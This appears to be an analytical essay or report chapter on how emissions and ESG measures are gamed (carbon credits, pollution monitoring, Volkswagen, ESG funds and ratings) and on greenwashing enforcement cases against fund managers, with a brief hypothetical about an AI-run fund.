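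Companies have done better on emissions from the electricity they buy, which they can report in two ways. Median emissions for S&P 500 companies fell by 39% between 2021 and 2025 when calculated from the average emissions of the local grid, and by 59% when each company's own renewable energy contracts and certificates were counted. The difference comes from those contracts and certificates rather than from cleaner grids or lower electricity use. Nvidia and T-Mobile reported zero emissions by the second method in 2025, but substantial emissions by the first.

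### Paying for emissions that never happened

A company can offset its own emissions by buying carbon credits, each of which certifies that someone else's project has avoided or removed a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can observe an avoided tonne, so the seller has to estimate what would have been emitted without the project, and earns more if that estimate is high. An auditor reviews the numbers, but the seller usually hires the auditor.

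Suppose a landowner says she would have cleared 100 hectares of forest, clears 20, and sells credits for the other 80. If she had intended to clear only 30, she sold credits for 80 hectares but saved 10.

In a 2024 review of studies covering about a fifth of all credits issued, Benedict Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16% of the credits matched real reductions. The share varied a great deal by type of project:

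| Project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying the industrial gas HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying the industrial gas SF6 | 16% |
| Cleaner cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No detectable reduction |
| Forest management in the US | No detectable reduction |

These figures, like the credits, rest on estimates of what would have happened without the projects, but the researchers had no credits to sell. Many of the wind farms were probably real and well run, but the review counted no emissions reductions from them because China would have built them anyway.

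Projects that destroy industrial gases do relatively well, partly because a factory can meter how much gas it burns. But accurate metering doesn't prevent gaming. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that chemical plants in Russia had produced record amounts of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying more of it. The plants did destroy the gas, but they had made some of it to be paid for destroying it.

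### Clean air every sixth day

In the United States, the EPA sets limits on fine particles in the air. A county that exceeds them faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. The EPA has let many sites measure only every sixth day, because daily monitoring costs about twice as much. It publishes the dates a year in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days near sites that measure air pollution one day in six. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. The gap was above 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean.

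The comparison is convincing because almost nothing else runs on a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or at sites that followed the same calendar for pollutants without a legal limit. Where the EPA retired a monitor, the gap closed because the air got dirtier on the former monitoring days.

Local governments seem to have helped cause the gap. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to do so on monitoring days. That increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so other methods must have contributed. Gaps tended to be larger in areas with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can presumably slow down for a day.

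The average distortion was small. If the air is 1.6% dirtier on the five days out of six when a monitor isn't sampling, the monitor understates the true average by about 1.3%. Most places may not have cheated. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that local governments switched them off when they expected bad air, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

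### A car that knew it was being tested

Volkswagen did something similar with far larger effects. Regulators limited nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars and tested the cars in a laboratory, where they followed a fixed driving pattern on rollers. The company's software recognised the test from signals such as steering and speed, and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when the EPA exposed it in 2015.

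The laboratory readings were accurate because the cars really were clean during the test. The counties' readings on monitoring days were accurate too. But a county has to persuade drivers and factories to hold back, which is expensive and only partly works, while software can make a car run cleanly in every test at almost no cost. That may be why the gap between monitored and unmonitored pollution was 1.6% for the counties and several thousand per cent for Volkswagen.

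Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. The software could not detect that the cars were being tested.

### Officials who report on themselves

Chinese local officials had more at stake than American executives with ESG bonuses, because their promotion depended partly on meeting environmental targets. The central government set the targets, but city environmental bureaus collected and submitted the readings without any outside check.

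From 2012 the central government automated the monitors, so readings went to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The reported level of PM10, a standard measure of particle pollution, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average level afterwards. Satellite readings showed no jump, and the PM10 instruments were the same as before, so the old reports must have left out roughly a third of the pollution.

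Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and 33 had clearly under-reported. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. The false figures probably also affected people's health, since online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply once the true numbers came out, though a public information campaign began at the same time. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis with different weather data and got much the same result.

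Automating China's air-monitoring stations didn't end the cheating. City governments still ran the stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities responded by giving their new monitors other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitoring stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. This happened only where the city's leaders were young enough for another promotion. After a contract, the stations reported cleaner air while satellites showed no change, and the city penalised fewer polluters near the stations. The paper's rough estimate is that the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit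 in those cities.

### What went with less gaming

Independent measurement has the best evidence behind it, provided the people measuring are also financially independent of those they measure. The strongest test was in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Evidence from the Chinese cities suggests that who pays the monitor matters even when the payment is for something other than monitoring.

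The evidence that unpredictable inspection reduces gaming is less direct. The EPA avoided a random schedule because it would have been harder to administer, so Zou could not compare one with the published calendar. But he found a much smaller gap, of less than 0.3%, at sites that measured every third day, which suggests that frequent checks can also reduce gaming. Volkswagen's cheating depended on a predictable test, because its software had to recognise when a car was being tested.

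Executives and bond issuers who set their own targets can choose ones that are easy to meet without falsifying anything. Having someone else set the target helps prevent this, but can make falsification more likely. Chinese officials had their targets set for them, and many falsified the readings. Outside targets therefore need outside measurement too, particularly when a person's career depends on the result.

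Tying rewards to measures may still do some good. Satellite readings over the Chinese cities fell between 2011 and 2016, so the air became cleaner even while some officials were cheating. The rewards for officials were only one part of a large national campaign, and nobody has isolated their effect. In the United States, earlier studies that Zou cites found that local governments cleaned up the air where monitors had recorded pollution above the limit, but the improvements were concentrated near those monitors.

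## Do ESG funds own better-behaved firms, and does their money change conduct?

An ESG fund can do good by owning companies that behave better than average, so that its savers don't profit from harm, or by getting companies to behave better. It can own better-behaved companies without changing how any company behaves, because it usually buys its shares from another investor and the company receives none of the money.

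### What the funds own

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, checked the companies in ESG funds against law-enforcement records instead of ratings. They compared 147 American funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 other funds run by the same managers in the same years (2010 to 2018). For each fund, they worked out how much of its money was in companies that a federal agency had penalised that year.

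| Type of violation | Share of the average fund's money | Difference for ESG funds |
|---|---|---|
| Labour (safety, wages) | 36.9% | +3.8 points |
| Environment | 15.1% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Consumer protection | 13.1% | −2.3 points |
| Any violation | 50.5% | +2.6 points |

In relative terms, the ESG funds did about 10% worse on labour law and 18% better on consumer law. According to the paper's summary, their companies also had worse environmental records. That is true of the fines, but the difference in how often agencies penalised the companies was too small to rule out chance. ESG funds were more likely to own companies that disclosed their carbon emissions. Those companies' direct emissions were no lower, and their indirect emissions, such as those from purchased electricity and suppliers, were higher.

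The labour result may partly reflect company size, because it measures only whether a company had any violations and, as with strikes, large employers are more likely to have at least one. The main comparison adjusts for how much each fund invests in technology, fossil fuels and "sin" stocks, but not for the size of the companies it owns.

The funds may have followed the ratings. The companies they held had higher ESG scores from KLD and Asset4, and those scores correlated with how much a company disclosed, not with its violations. The median labour penalty was under $20,000, and the federal safety agency cannot raise a fine when a worker dies. Fines that small barely affect a company's finances, so a rater that judges by financial materiality could ignore them and still follow its own rules.

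Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest funds in their sample, which held 97% of the sample's money. In 22 of them, the manager gave ESG matters as a reason to buy or avoid shares without mentioning financial consequences. This weakens the defence that the funds promised only to avoid financial risk. The ESG funds also charged higher fees and earned lower returns than the same managers' other funds.

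In another well-known study, Davidson Heath, Daniele Macciocchi, Roni Michaely and Matthew Ringgenberg found that socially responsible funds did choose companies with less pollution, more satisfied employees and safer workplaces. The two studies conflict most directly over safety, and company size may explain some of the conflict. Together, they don't settle whether ESG funds own better-behaved companies, but any advantage is small enough to disappear when researchers change the measure.

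### Investors who sign a pledge

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which large investors set up in 2006 with support from the United Nations, commit signatories to considering ESG issues when they invest. By the end of 2021 the PRI had almost 4,000 signatories, who managed more than $120 trillion.

*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared the average ESG scores of shares held by signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) with those of shares held by other institutions. Outside the United States, signatories scored 13% of a standard deviation higher, and their scores rose after they signed. American signatories scored no higher than other American investors, even when they told the PRI that they applied ESG methods to all their shares. Those that reported applying no ESG methods scored 26% of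 a standard deviation lower than investors who had never signed.

American institutions had a commercial reason to sign. They attracted more money after signing, unlike signatories elsewhere, and were more likely to sign after a period of poor returns. Raghunandan and Rajgopal summarise a 2021 study by Kim and Yoon that found a similar pattern among American funds. Inflows rose by 4.3% after signing, while ESG scores did not improve and returns fell.

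Legal doubt may also have held American signatories back. US regulators have changed their minds about whether a manager who considers ESG issues is neglecting the duty to act in savers' financial interest. In Britain, the Law Commission said in 2013 that managers could consider ESG issues, and British signatories' scores then improved relative to other British investors' scores. This evidence comes from only one country, but it suggests that some signatories who did nothing were sincere.

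All these comparisons use ESG ratings, so even the better result outside the United States shows only that signatories own highly rated companies. Bams and van der Kroft warned that such companies may promise a lot and perform poorly.

### Higher scores from a larger peer group

Fund managers might use ratings as a starting point and then check each company themselves. Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi (2023), in *Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?*, tested this with a change in scores that had nothing to do with conduct. Refinitiv scores a company on each item by its rank in its industry:

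score = (companies that do worse + ½ × companies that do the same, including itself) / companies with data

In 2015 Refinitiv began extending its American coverage from the Russell 1000, an index of the largest companies, to the Russell 3000. The added companies were smaller and mostly scored worse, so the existing companies rose in the ranking.

Suppose Tarn Mill is one of 20 rated paper makers and does better than eight of them. Its score is (8 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.43, which Refinitiv calls "satisfactory". Refinitiv then adds 20 smaller paper makers, and Tarn Mill does better than 16 of those. Its score becomes (24 + 0.5) / 40 = 0.61, or "good". An index that admits only companies scoring above 0.5 would now include the mill.

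The real companies' scores rose by an average of 19.3 points out of 100, while Sustainalytics and KLD scores for the same companies barely changed. Companies near the bottom of the old ranking gained much more than those at the top. Choi and colleagues found no accompanying change in the companies' toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions, legal violations or board diversity.

ESG funds became more likely than other funds to hold the companies whose scores had risen. They did not put more money into the companies they already held, so they seem to have used the rating to screen which companies to buy. The effect was strongest in index funds, which have little choice if their index uses the score. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?*, the version published in *Management Science*, also found the effect in actively managed ESG funds, particularly those with less money,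 lower fees and more companies to follow.

The estimate shrank between versions of the paper. In the 2023 draft, the chance that an ESG fund held an affected company rose by 1.02 percentage points relative to other funds. *Do investors respond to mechanical changes in ESG ratings?*, Altiorem's summary of a later version based on the same 2015 event, puts the increase at about 0.3 percentage points, or 20% of an average chance of 1.5%.

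Refinitiv may not account for all of the effect. Choi and colleagues compared 2015 with 2016, and in March 2016 Morningstar began rating funds on the ESG scores of their holdings. Those ratings may have led ESG funds to favour large companies, which tend to score well with most raters.

Two similar studies of different events found that professional investors did not react. In 2018 Sustainalytics reversed its rating scale so that low numbers became good. Microsoft's score went from 75, which was strong on the old scale, to 13.8, which was strong on the new one. *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance* (Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, 2022) found that when the new numbers reached Morningstar's and Yahoo's public websites a year later, small investors sold the shares whose numbers had fallen most. Prices took about five months to recover. Mutual funds did not react, though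 many had probably been using the new scale for a year.

The other study is about MSCI's 2010 change to the KLD ratings. According to Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*, companies that gained from the new method had 16.9% more individual shareholders in the following years, but institutions did not respond. This doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues, because ESG funds hold a small share of institutional money and their purchases could easily be too small to notice in the total.

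### Window dressing

When Morningstar began rating funds from one to five globes, fund managers had a score of their own to manage. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman estimated in 2019 that the rating's launch brought an extra $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds and took $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds.

Morningstar calculates the rating from the shares a fund reports holding, and American funds report at the end of each quarter. A manager could therefore buy highly rated shares just before that date and sell them just after. Outsiders can't see what the fund holds between reports, but they can see its daily returns. In *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window-Dressing by Mutual Funds?*, Chen, Chen and You used those returns to work out what a fund probably held.

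Suppose shares with high ESG ratings beat those with low ratings by 1% one day. The portfolio that a fund reported would have gained an extra 0.3% from this, but the fund itself gained only an extra 0.1%. It was probably holding fewer highly rated shares than it had reported.

This gap widened after March 2016, and more so for funds near the border between four and five globes and for funds with poor returns, withdrawals or an ESG label. It was also larger for Sustainalytics scores, which Morningstar used, than for MSCI scores, which only paying subscribers could see at fund level. A general shift towards ESG shares can't explain the pattern. Chen and colleagues used the holdings reported at the start of each quarter, so a fund steadily buying highly rated shares would have shown a gap in the opposite direction.

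Share prices are consistent with this. Shares with the best ESG scores made unusual gains in the five trading days before the end of a quarter and fell back in the five days after. A fund that window-dresses therefore tends to buy when prices are high and sell when they are low, and its savers also pay for both rounds of trading.

Fund managers have the most to gain near a rating threshold. *How Do Investors React to ESG-related Information?* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies WIND, China's main financial data platform, which published ESG ratings for companies in 2021 and for funds in 2022. WIND gives an AAA to the top 2.5% of funds. Funds just above that cut-off received 23% more net inflows per quarter than funds just below it, although their holdings must have been almost equally good. There was no similar jump at lower cut-offs, or before the fund ratings were published, when investors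 could have calculated a fund's score themselves from the company ratings.

The investors paid no attention to the funds' ESG ratings in earlier years, and inflows were larger when other raters gave a fund's holdings low scores. Similarly, Rzeźnik and colleagues found that American savers did not move their money when Morningstar's globe ratings changed in 2019.

### Trading ahead of the rater

Some funds seem to try to profit from coming ESG upgrades. MSCI updates the data behind its ratings throughout the year but usually revises each rating only about once a year. In *Can US equity funds time ESG score updates?*, Darolles, Faverjon and Lambert (2026) trained a statistical model to predict the new scores from that data. The predictions were rough, explaining 38% of the variation in scores. Even so, between 2007 and 2022, buying stocks likely to be upgraded and betting against those likely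 to be downgraded would have earned about 0.13% a month beyond what market movements explain.

The researchers then looked for funds whose daily returns rose and fell with this strategy. These funds built up their holdings in a company over the year before its upgrade and sold soon afterwards, so they were not buying the shares because of the company's conduct. Some funds with top Morningstar ratings sold before the upgrade and bought back afterwards. They presumably sold some of those shares to the funds following the strategy.

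The study reports that the share of funds using the strategy rose from 3.9% in 2007 to 13.9% in 2022. It counted a fund as a user if the link with its returns was positive and significant at the 10% level. About 5% of funds would pass this test by luck, so the 2007 figure is no evidence that any fund was using the strategy. The 2022 figure is well above 5%, but many of those funds are probably false positives, especially since the average fund passed the test for only 1.36 quarters.

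### What companies do after a downgrade

ESG funds' trading could still be useful if companies behaved better to attract the funds' money. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, by Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, which linked American ESG funds' holdings to MSCI's ratings alone, also examines the effect on companies. After MSCI downgraded a company, those funds sold its shares gradually over up to two years. Fund managers who saw the downgrade as important news would have sold at once, so these managers were probably selling to comply with their funds' rules.

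Downgraded companies' shares returned 2.37% less than expected over the following year, and upgrades had a weaker positive effect. But neither downgrades nor upgrades made a detectable difference to how much companies invested.

A rough calculation suggests why. A simple formula values a share at next year's dividend divided by investors' required return minus the dividend growth rate. If that difference is 4 percentage points, a 2.37% fall in the price corresponds to a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the required return. Few factories are worth building at a required return of 8% but not at 8.1%.

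After a rating change, companies changed only their governance practices. According to a passage from the study quoted by FaithInvest, they improved governance after a downgrade and let it slip after an upgrade, as they might if they wanted only an adequate rating. Governance also costs less to change than equipment such as a furnace, and it makes up a large share of MSCI's rating.

When Refinitiv began marking companies down for leaving questions blank in 2020, they produced more reports, set up committees and ran surveys, according to Kiesel and Schnitzler's *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024). Some of these steps may lead to better conduct later, but the companies mainly did what the new scoring rewarded.

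Some evidence suggests that ratings matter more than this to companies' finances. Davani, in *The Effects of ESG Ratings on Firms' Financial Decisions*, compared companies just above a rating threshold with those just below it. The higher-rated companies had more ESG investors among their owners and a lower perceived cost of equity, the return shareholders are thought to require. A lower cost of equity could encourage these companies to expand, but that would help the world only if the higher rating had gone to the better-behaved company, and companies close to a threshold hardly differ.

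Heath and his colleagues tested more directly whether ESG money changes conduct. They used the launch of Morningstar's globe ratings, which moved money between funds for reasons unrelated to the companies they held. Companies that gained socially responsible owners this way did not pollute less or treat their workers better.

### When dearer capital means more pollution

Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023) that selling the shares of polluting companies can lead those companies to pollute more. Many investors hope that such sales will reduce pollution by raising the companies' cost of capital.

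They sorted large American companies by greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue and called the top fifth brown and the bottom fifth green. Brown companies included energy and building materials producers, and green ones included insurers and healthcare companies. The average brown company emitted 261 times as much per unit of revenue as the average green one. A green company that emits 1 tonne per million dollars of revenue can therefore save at most 1 tonne, while a brown company that emits 261 tonnes would save 2.6 tonnes by cutting its emissions by 1%.

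So cheaper capital for green companies can't achieve much, and Hartzmark and Shue found that it barely changed those companies' emissions. When capital became more expensive for brown companies, their emissions relative to revenue rose. Hartzmark and Shue's explanation is that a company short of money runs its old equipment harder, which brings in money at once, because cleaner production often needs a large investment now and pays back slowly.

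Suppose a cleaner boiler would cost Tarn Mill €10 million and save it €1 million a year in fuel for 20 years. If the mill's cost of capital is 7%, those savings are worth €10.6 million today, so it buys the boiler. At 9%, they are worth only €9.1 million, so it keeps its old oil boiler.

Hartzmark and Shue also found that brown companies had little financial reason to reform. Sustainable investors tend to reward percentage cuts, so an insurer that halves its small emissions looks better than a cement maker that cuts its much larger emissions by 5%.

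This argument has several limits. A higher cost of capital also discourages companies from building new coal plants and opening new oil fields, which need large investments too. A brown company that shrinks may pollute less in total even if it pollutes more per dollar of revenue. Pollution per dollar of revenue can also rise in a bad year simply because revenue has fallen. Hartzmark and Shue studied all kinds of financial pressure on companies, most of it much stronger than the pressure from ESG funds.

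Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that selling by socially minded investors had changed the cost of capital of the companies they avoided by only 0.0044 percentage points. If that is roughly right, selling has had little effect so far, good or bad. The 0.1 points implied by the MSCI downgrades is much larger, but still small compared with the two points that stopped Tarn Mill's boiler. Hartzmark and Shue's result would matter more if investors made capital expensive for polluters.

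### Selling or voting

An investor who keeps the shares can vote on directors and shareholder proposals and press managers privately, which is known as engagement. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022) explain why voting and engagement could work better than selling, even if investors care only slightly about other people.

Suppose Tarn Mill could stop polluting the river for €1 million a year, which would save its neighbours €3 million of harm. An investor who owns 0.01% of the mill would lose €100. If she values a gain of €1,000 to other people as much as €1 for herself, the net gain of €2 million is worth €2,000 to her, so she votes for the clean-up. If most shareholders feel the same way, the vote passes. If she sells instead, someone else buys the shares and the mill keeps polluting. Selling works only if so many investors refuse to own the mill that its lower share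 price costs the owners more than the clean-up would.

The evidence for engagement is encouraging but limited. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li (2015) studied 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to influence 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded, and share returns over the year after a success were about 7% higher than expected. Failed attempts did not hurt returns. But an attempt counted as successful if the company did what the manager asked, which was not always a measurable change in conduct.

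In a later study of pollution at individual plants, S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan, Kunal Sachdeva and Varun Sharma examined a campaign by New York City's pension funds. From 2014, the funds pressed companies to let shareholders nominate directors, choosing many of the companies for their carbon emissions. The targeted companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions, apparently by spending more on pollution control, and the air near their plants became cleaner. These cuts are better evidence of changed conduct than a higher rating, and unlike the sale of a dirty plant, they meant less pollution for people living nearby.

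Most ESG investors don't put much effort into changing how companies behave. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that American PRI signatories reported less engagement than signatories elsewhere, and that those who did report it had no better portfolio scores in later years. Choi and colleagues found no rise in environmental or social proposals at the companies that ESG funds had bought because of their inflated scores. Large managers' support for such proposals can also fall. BlackRock, the largest manager, supported about 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. It said many of the later proposals were too prescriptive or unnecessary, which may be true of some.

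The threat of selling is still useful, because managers have more reason to listen to a shareholder who might leave. Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier have argued that investors should be willing to own a company in a dirty industry if it cleans up more than its rivals. A blanket ban gives such a company nothing to gain by improving. Under their approach, investors reward reductions in harm, so they need to measure them properly.

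The AI fund could rarely sell its holdings, because there would be few other buyers, but it would control nearly every shareholder vote and could order a mill to replace its boiler. It would also decide how much money each company received. If a badly designed social term led it to withhold capital from polluting companies, the problem that Hartzmark and Shue describe could become much worse than in today's markets, because a cement maker that the fund refused to finance would have almost nowhere else to borrow money for a cleaner kiln.

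## What have courts and regulators established about greenwashing by funds?

Since 2022, American, Australian and German authorities have taken action against several large fund managers for misdescribing their ESG investing. The authorities often used internal emails and research notes as evidence.

The findings differ in strength. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled all five of its cases described here. In each, it published its findings and the manager paid without admitting or denying them. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) took its four cases to court, where a judge examined the evidence or the agreed facts and gave reasons.

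### Inflated coverage

Invesco and DWS both claimed to practise "ESG integration". The phrase usually means that a manager considers ESG factors when choosing investments but doesn't promise to exclude any investment.

Between 2020 and 2022 Invesco, an American asset manager, told clients that 70% to 94% of its parent company's assets were ESG integrated, according to the SEC (2024). Those figures included exchange-traded funds that tracked an ordinary share index, such as the Nasdaq-100, without considering ESG. These funds held about a third of the assets, so at most about two-thirds could have been ESG integrated.

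Invesco had a commercial reason to want a high number. In 2019 its ESG team estimated that clients with at least $370 billion at the company were at risk of leaving, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Adviser Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025). Yet Invesco never wrote down what "ESG integration" meant.

In mid-2021, senior index-fund staff learned that the ESG team had counted their funds as ESG-integrated. One wrote that clients had not hired Invesco in those products "to express an ESG tilt", according to *SEC Fines Invesco Advisers $17.5M For 'Misleading' ESG Claims*. Employees proposed limiting the company's target of 100% integration to actively managed funds and ESG index funds, but Invesco didn't change the target.

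Invesco paid $17.5 million in November 2024 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. A spokesperson pointed out that the SEC had found nothing wrong with the descriptions of individual funds. This is fair, since a saver in one of Invesco's ESG funds may have got what the brochure promised. The inflated number described the whole company, so it mattered mainly to clients choosing between managers.

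DWS, an asset manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, published a policy requiring its analysts to include important ESG matters in their research. In late 2020 its staff checked a sample of that year's research notes and found that only about 54% of those on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023). DWS left the policy on its website and did not revise what it told prospective clients.

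The SEC's finding was about DWS's controls, because an analyst whose note doesn't mention ESG may have considered it and found nothing important to report. DWS had no reliable way of knowing whether its analysts followed the policy, so it had no basis for telling clients that they did. In 2018 and 2019, the team responsible for ESG integration was one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional checks.

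DWS also paid a magazine to run an interview in which an executive said that every DWS investment team used its ESG ratings tool to make decisions. The company's reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published version still said "every", and DWS didn't notice.

Desiree Fixler, DWS's former chief sustainability officer, brought the case to light in 2021. She said publicly that DWS had exaggerated its ESG record and fired her for raising concerns internally, according to ESG Dive. DWS settled with the SEC for $19 million in September 2023, without admitting or denying the findings. The $25 million total in the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) includes $6 million for an unrelated anti-money laundering failure. The SEC needed to show only negligence for the ESG charges.

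Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS another €25 million in April 2025. IPE reported that when they first raided its offices in 2022, they said they had evidence that DWS considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to its funds' prospectuses. They based the fine on narrower findings that slogans such as its claim to be an ESG "leader" did not match reality, and that DWS had been negligent. DWS (2025) accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant". Because it didn't contest the case, no court ruled on the prosecutors' original suspicion.

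Two earlier SEC settlements, also reached without admission of wrongdoing, concerned reviews that managers skipped or did late. BNY Mellon paid $1.5 million in May 2022. It had implied that every investment in certain funds had passed an ESG quality review, but 67 of 185 investments in one fund had no review score when the fund bought them. Goldman Sachs paid $4 million that November. Its staff were supposed to complete an ESG questionnaire on each company before choosing it for a fund, but they completed many questionnaires afterwards.

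### Screens that let companies through

A screen is a rule that excludes certain investments, such as shares in tobacco companies. It is easier to check than ESG integration, because an outsider can compare the rule with the fund's holdings.

In August 2018 Vanguard launched an "Ethically Conscious" bond fund in Australia. It tracked an index that Bloomberg had designed at Vanguard's request, and MSCI screened bonds for Bloomberg. In February 2021 about 74% of the fund by value had not been screened, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024).

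That number makes the fund look worse than it was. Government debt made up about half of the broader index, and a screen for alcohol or coal companies does not obviously apply to governments. Among company bonds, only 6.4% had not been screened. MSCI generally did not research private companies, and when several companies shared a stock exchange code, it checked only the one with the most debt. The fund did hold at least 23 bonds, from 12 issuers, that broke its own rules.

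The fund's official disclosure documents and website said that Vanguard screened bonds issued by companies, which was nearly true. A press release and two recorded talks by a senior manager gave the impression that it screened everything. MSCI had told that manager in July 2018 that the screen did not cover government bonds or securitised loans. The judge found that Vanguard had shown reckless disregard for the accuracy of the press release and talks. He considered the documents and website a very substantial failure of compliance, but not reckless.

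Nine days before the press release, an association that certifies responsible funds also warned Vanguard that its documents did not accurately describe the fund, because the screen covered only 15% to 16% of it. A Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48%, but by the court's later numbers it was about 26%.

In February 2021 Vanguard identified the problem itself, halted trading in the exchange-traded version of the fund and reported it to ASIC. Vanguard admitted most of the allegations but disputed whether its documents and website had promised to screen all bonds or only company bonds, and the court agreed with Vanguard on that point. ASIC asked for a penalty of A$21.6 million, and Vanguard suggested A$9 million to A$11.25 million. In September 2024 the judge set the penalty at A$12.9 million.

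Withdrawals from the fund did not noticeably rise when Vanguard disclosed the error, and Vanguard's lawyers argued that this showed investors cared little about the screening. The judge disagreed, because tax and recent returns also affect the decision to sell. However, ASIC had no evidence that any particular investor had bought because of the claims.

Mercer, which runs a large Australian pension fund, said its seven "Sustainable Plus" investment options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels, but the options held shares in such companies. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024) records that Mercer admitted the breaches. Mercer paid A$11.3 million.

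Active Super, another pension fund, had 86,547 members and A$14.7 billion. It claimed to have excluded gambling, coal and oil sands while it still had money in all three. It was the only manager described here that took the main allegations to trial. It argued that members would distinguish between shares it owned directly and shares it held through pooled funds. The judge did not accept this, and in 2025 the court set a penalty of A$10.5 million.

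In both pension cases, ASIC compared the fund's claims with its holdings. Australian pension funds have had to publish their holdings since 2022, so members can make the same comparison, although few are likely to go through a list of thousands of companies.

In the United States, the SEC found in October 2024 that WisdomTree had told investors three of its funds avoided all companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco, but the funds held companies that mined coal, distributed gas or sold cigarettes. This happened because the data WisdomTree had bought from outside suppliers did not identify all such companies. WisdomTree paid $4 million without admitting or denying the findings.

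### Monitoring that nobody did

The smallest and most revealing case involves Fiducian, an Australian manager that ran the Diversified Social Aspirations Fund from 2015 to 2024. The fund had 453 investors over its lifetime and A$15.6 million when it closed. In the fund's documents, Fiducian promised to invest in companies that aimed to be positive for society and the environment, and said it "routinely monitored" what its outside managers held.

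Fiducian put the money into two portfolios run by other firms, which chose the shares and applied their own screens. Neither firm's screens excluded fossil fuels completely, and one firm's were guidelines it didn't have to follow. At various times the portfolios held the miner BHP and the oil and gas companies Woodside, Santos and Shell.

According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *In the matter of Fiducian Investment Management Services Pty Ltd* (2026), Fiducian's investment committee monitored only financial performance. Nobody compared the holdings or the outside managers' screens with the promises in the documents, and Fiducian never obtained a complete list of one portfolio's holdings.

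In August 2020, just after Fiducian added a website feature that let clients see some of the fund's holdings, one of its own financial advisers called the fund "potentially the least 'green' investment product in the sustainable market". More complaints followed. In October 2021 an employee sent the board a paper suggesting that the fund exclude fossil fuels. The executive chair replied the next day that ESG was "still a fad" and deserved little time or money. Another director wrote that there was no need to promote the topic "unless we receive planner pressure", meaning pressure from the advisers.

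ASIC sued in October 2025. Fiducian admitted the breaches, and in August 2026 the court approved the A$7.3 million penalty that both sides had proposed. Of that, A$2.3 million was for misleading the public and A$5 million was for failing to run the fund with reasonable care. It was the first greenwashing penalty in Australia for breach of that duty, according to ASIC's *Court orders Fiducian Investment Management Services to pay $7.3 million penalty* (2026).

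ASIC and Fiducian agreed that the company had been careless, not deliberate or reckless. That description is generous, because the board read a clear warning and dismissed it within a week. Because the case settled, nobody cross-examined the directors.

### The people who already knew

At Invesco, DWS, Vanguard and Fiducian, staff or advisers had noticed the problem at least a year before the company dealt with it. Sometimes the warning didn't reach the people responsible for the claims. At Vanguard, the team that knew about the limits of the screen was not the team that had to keep the fund's documents accurate. At Fiducian, however, the directors who received the warning also approved the documents.

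These cases depended heavily on people who disagreed with each other in writing. An AI system that both managed a fund and wrote its reports would at least have access to a list of what the fund owned. But there might be no emails from an annoyed financial adviser, and there would be no one like Desiree Fixler to contact a newspaper.

### Penalties and the money at stake

In two cases the court had figures for what the manager had earned from the misdescribed fund:

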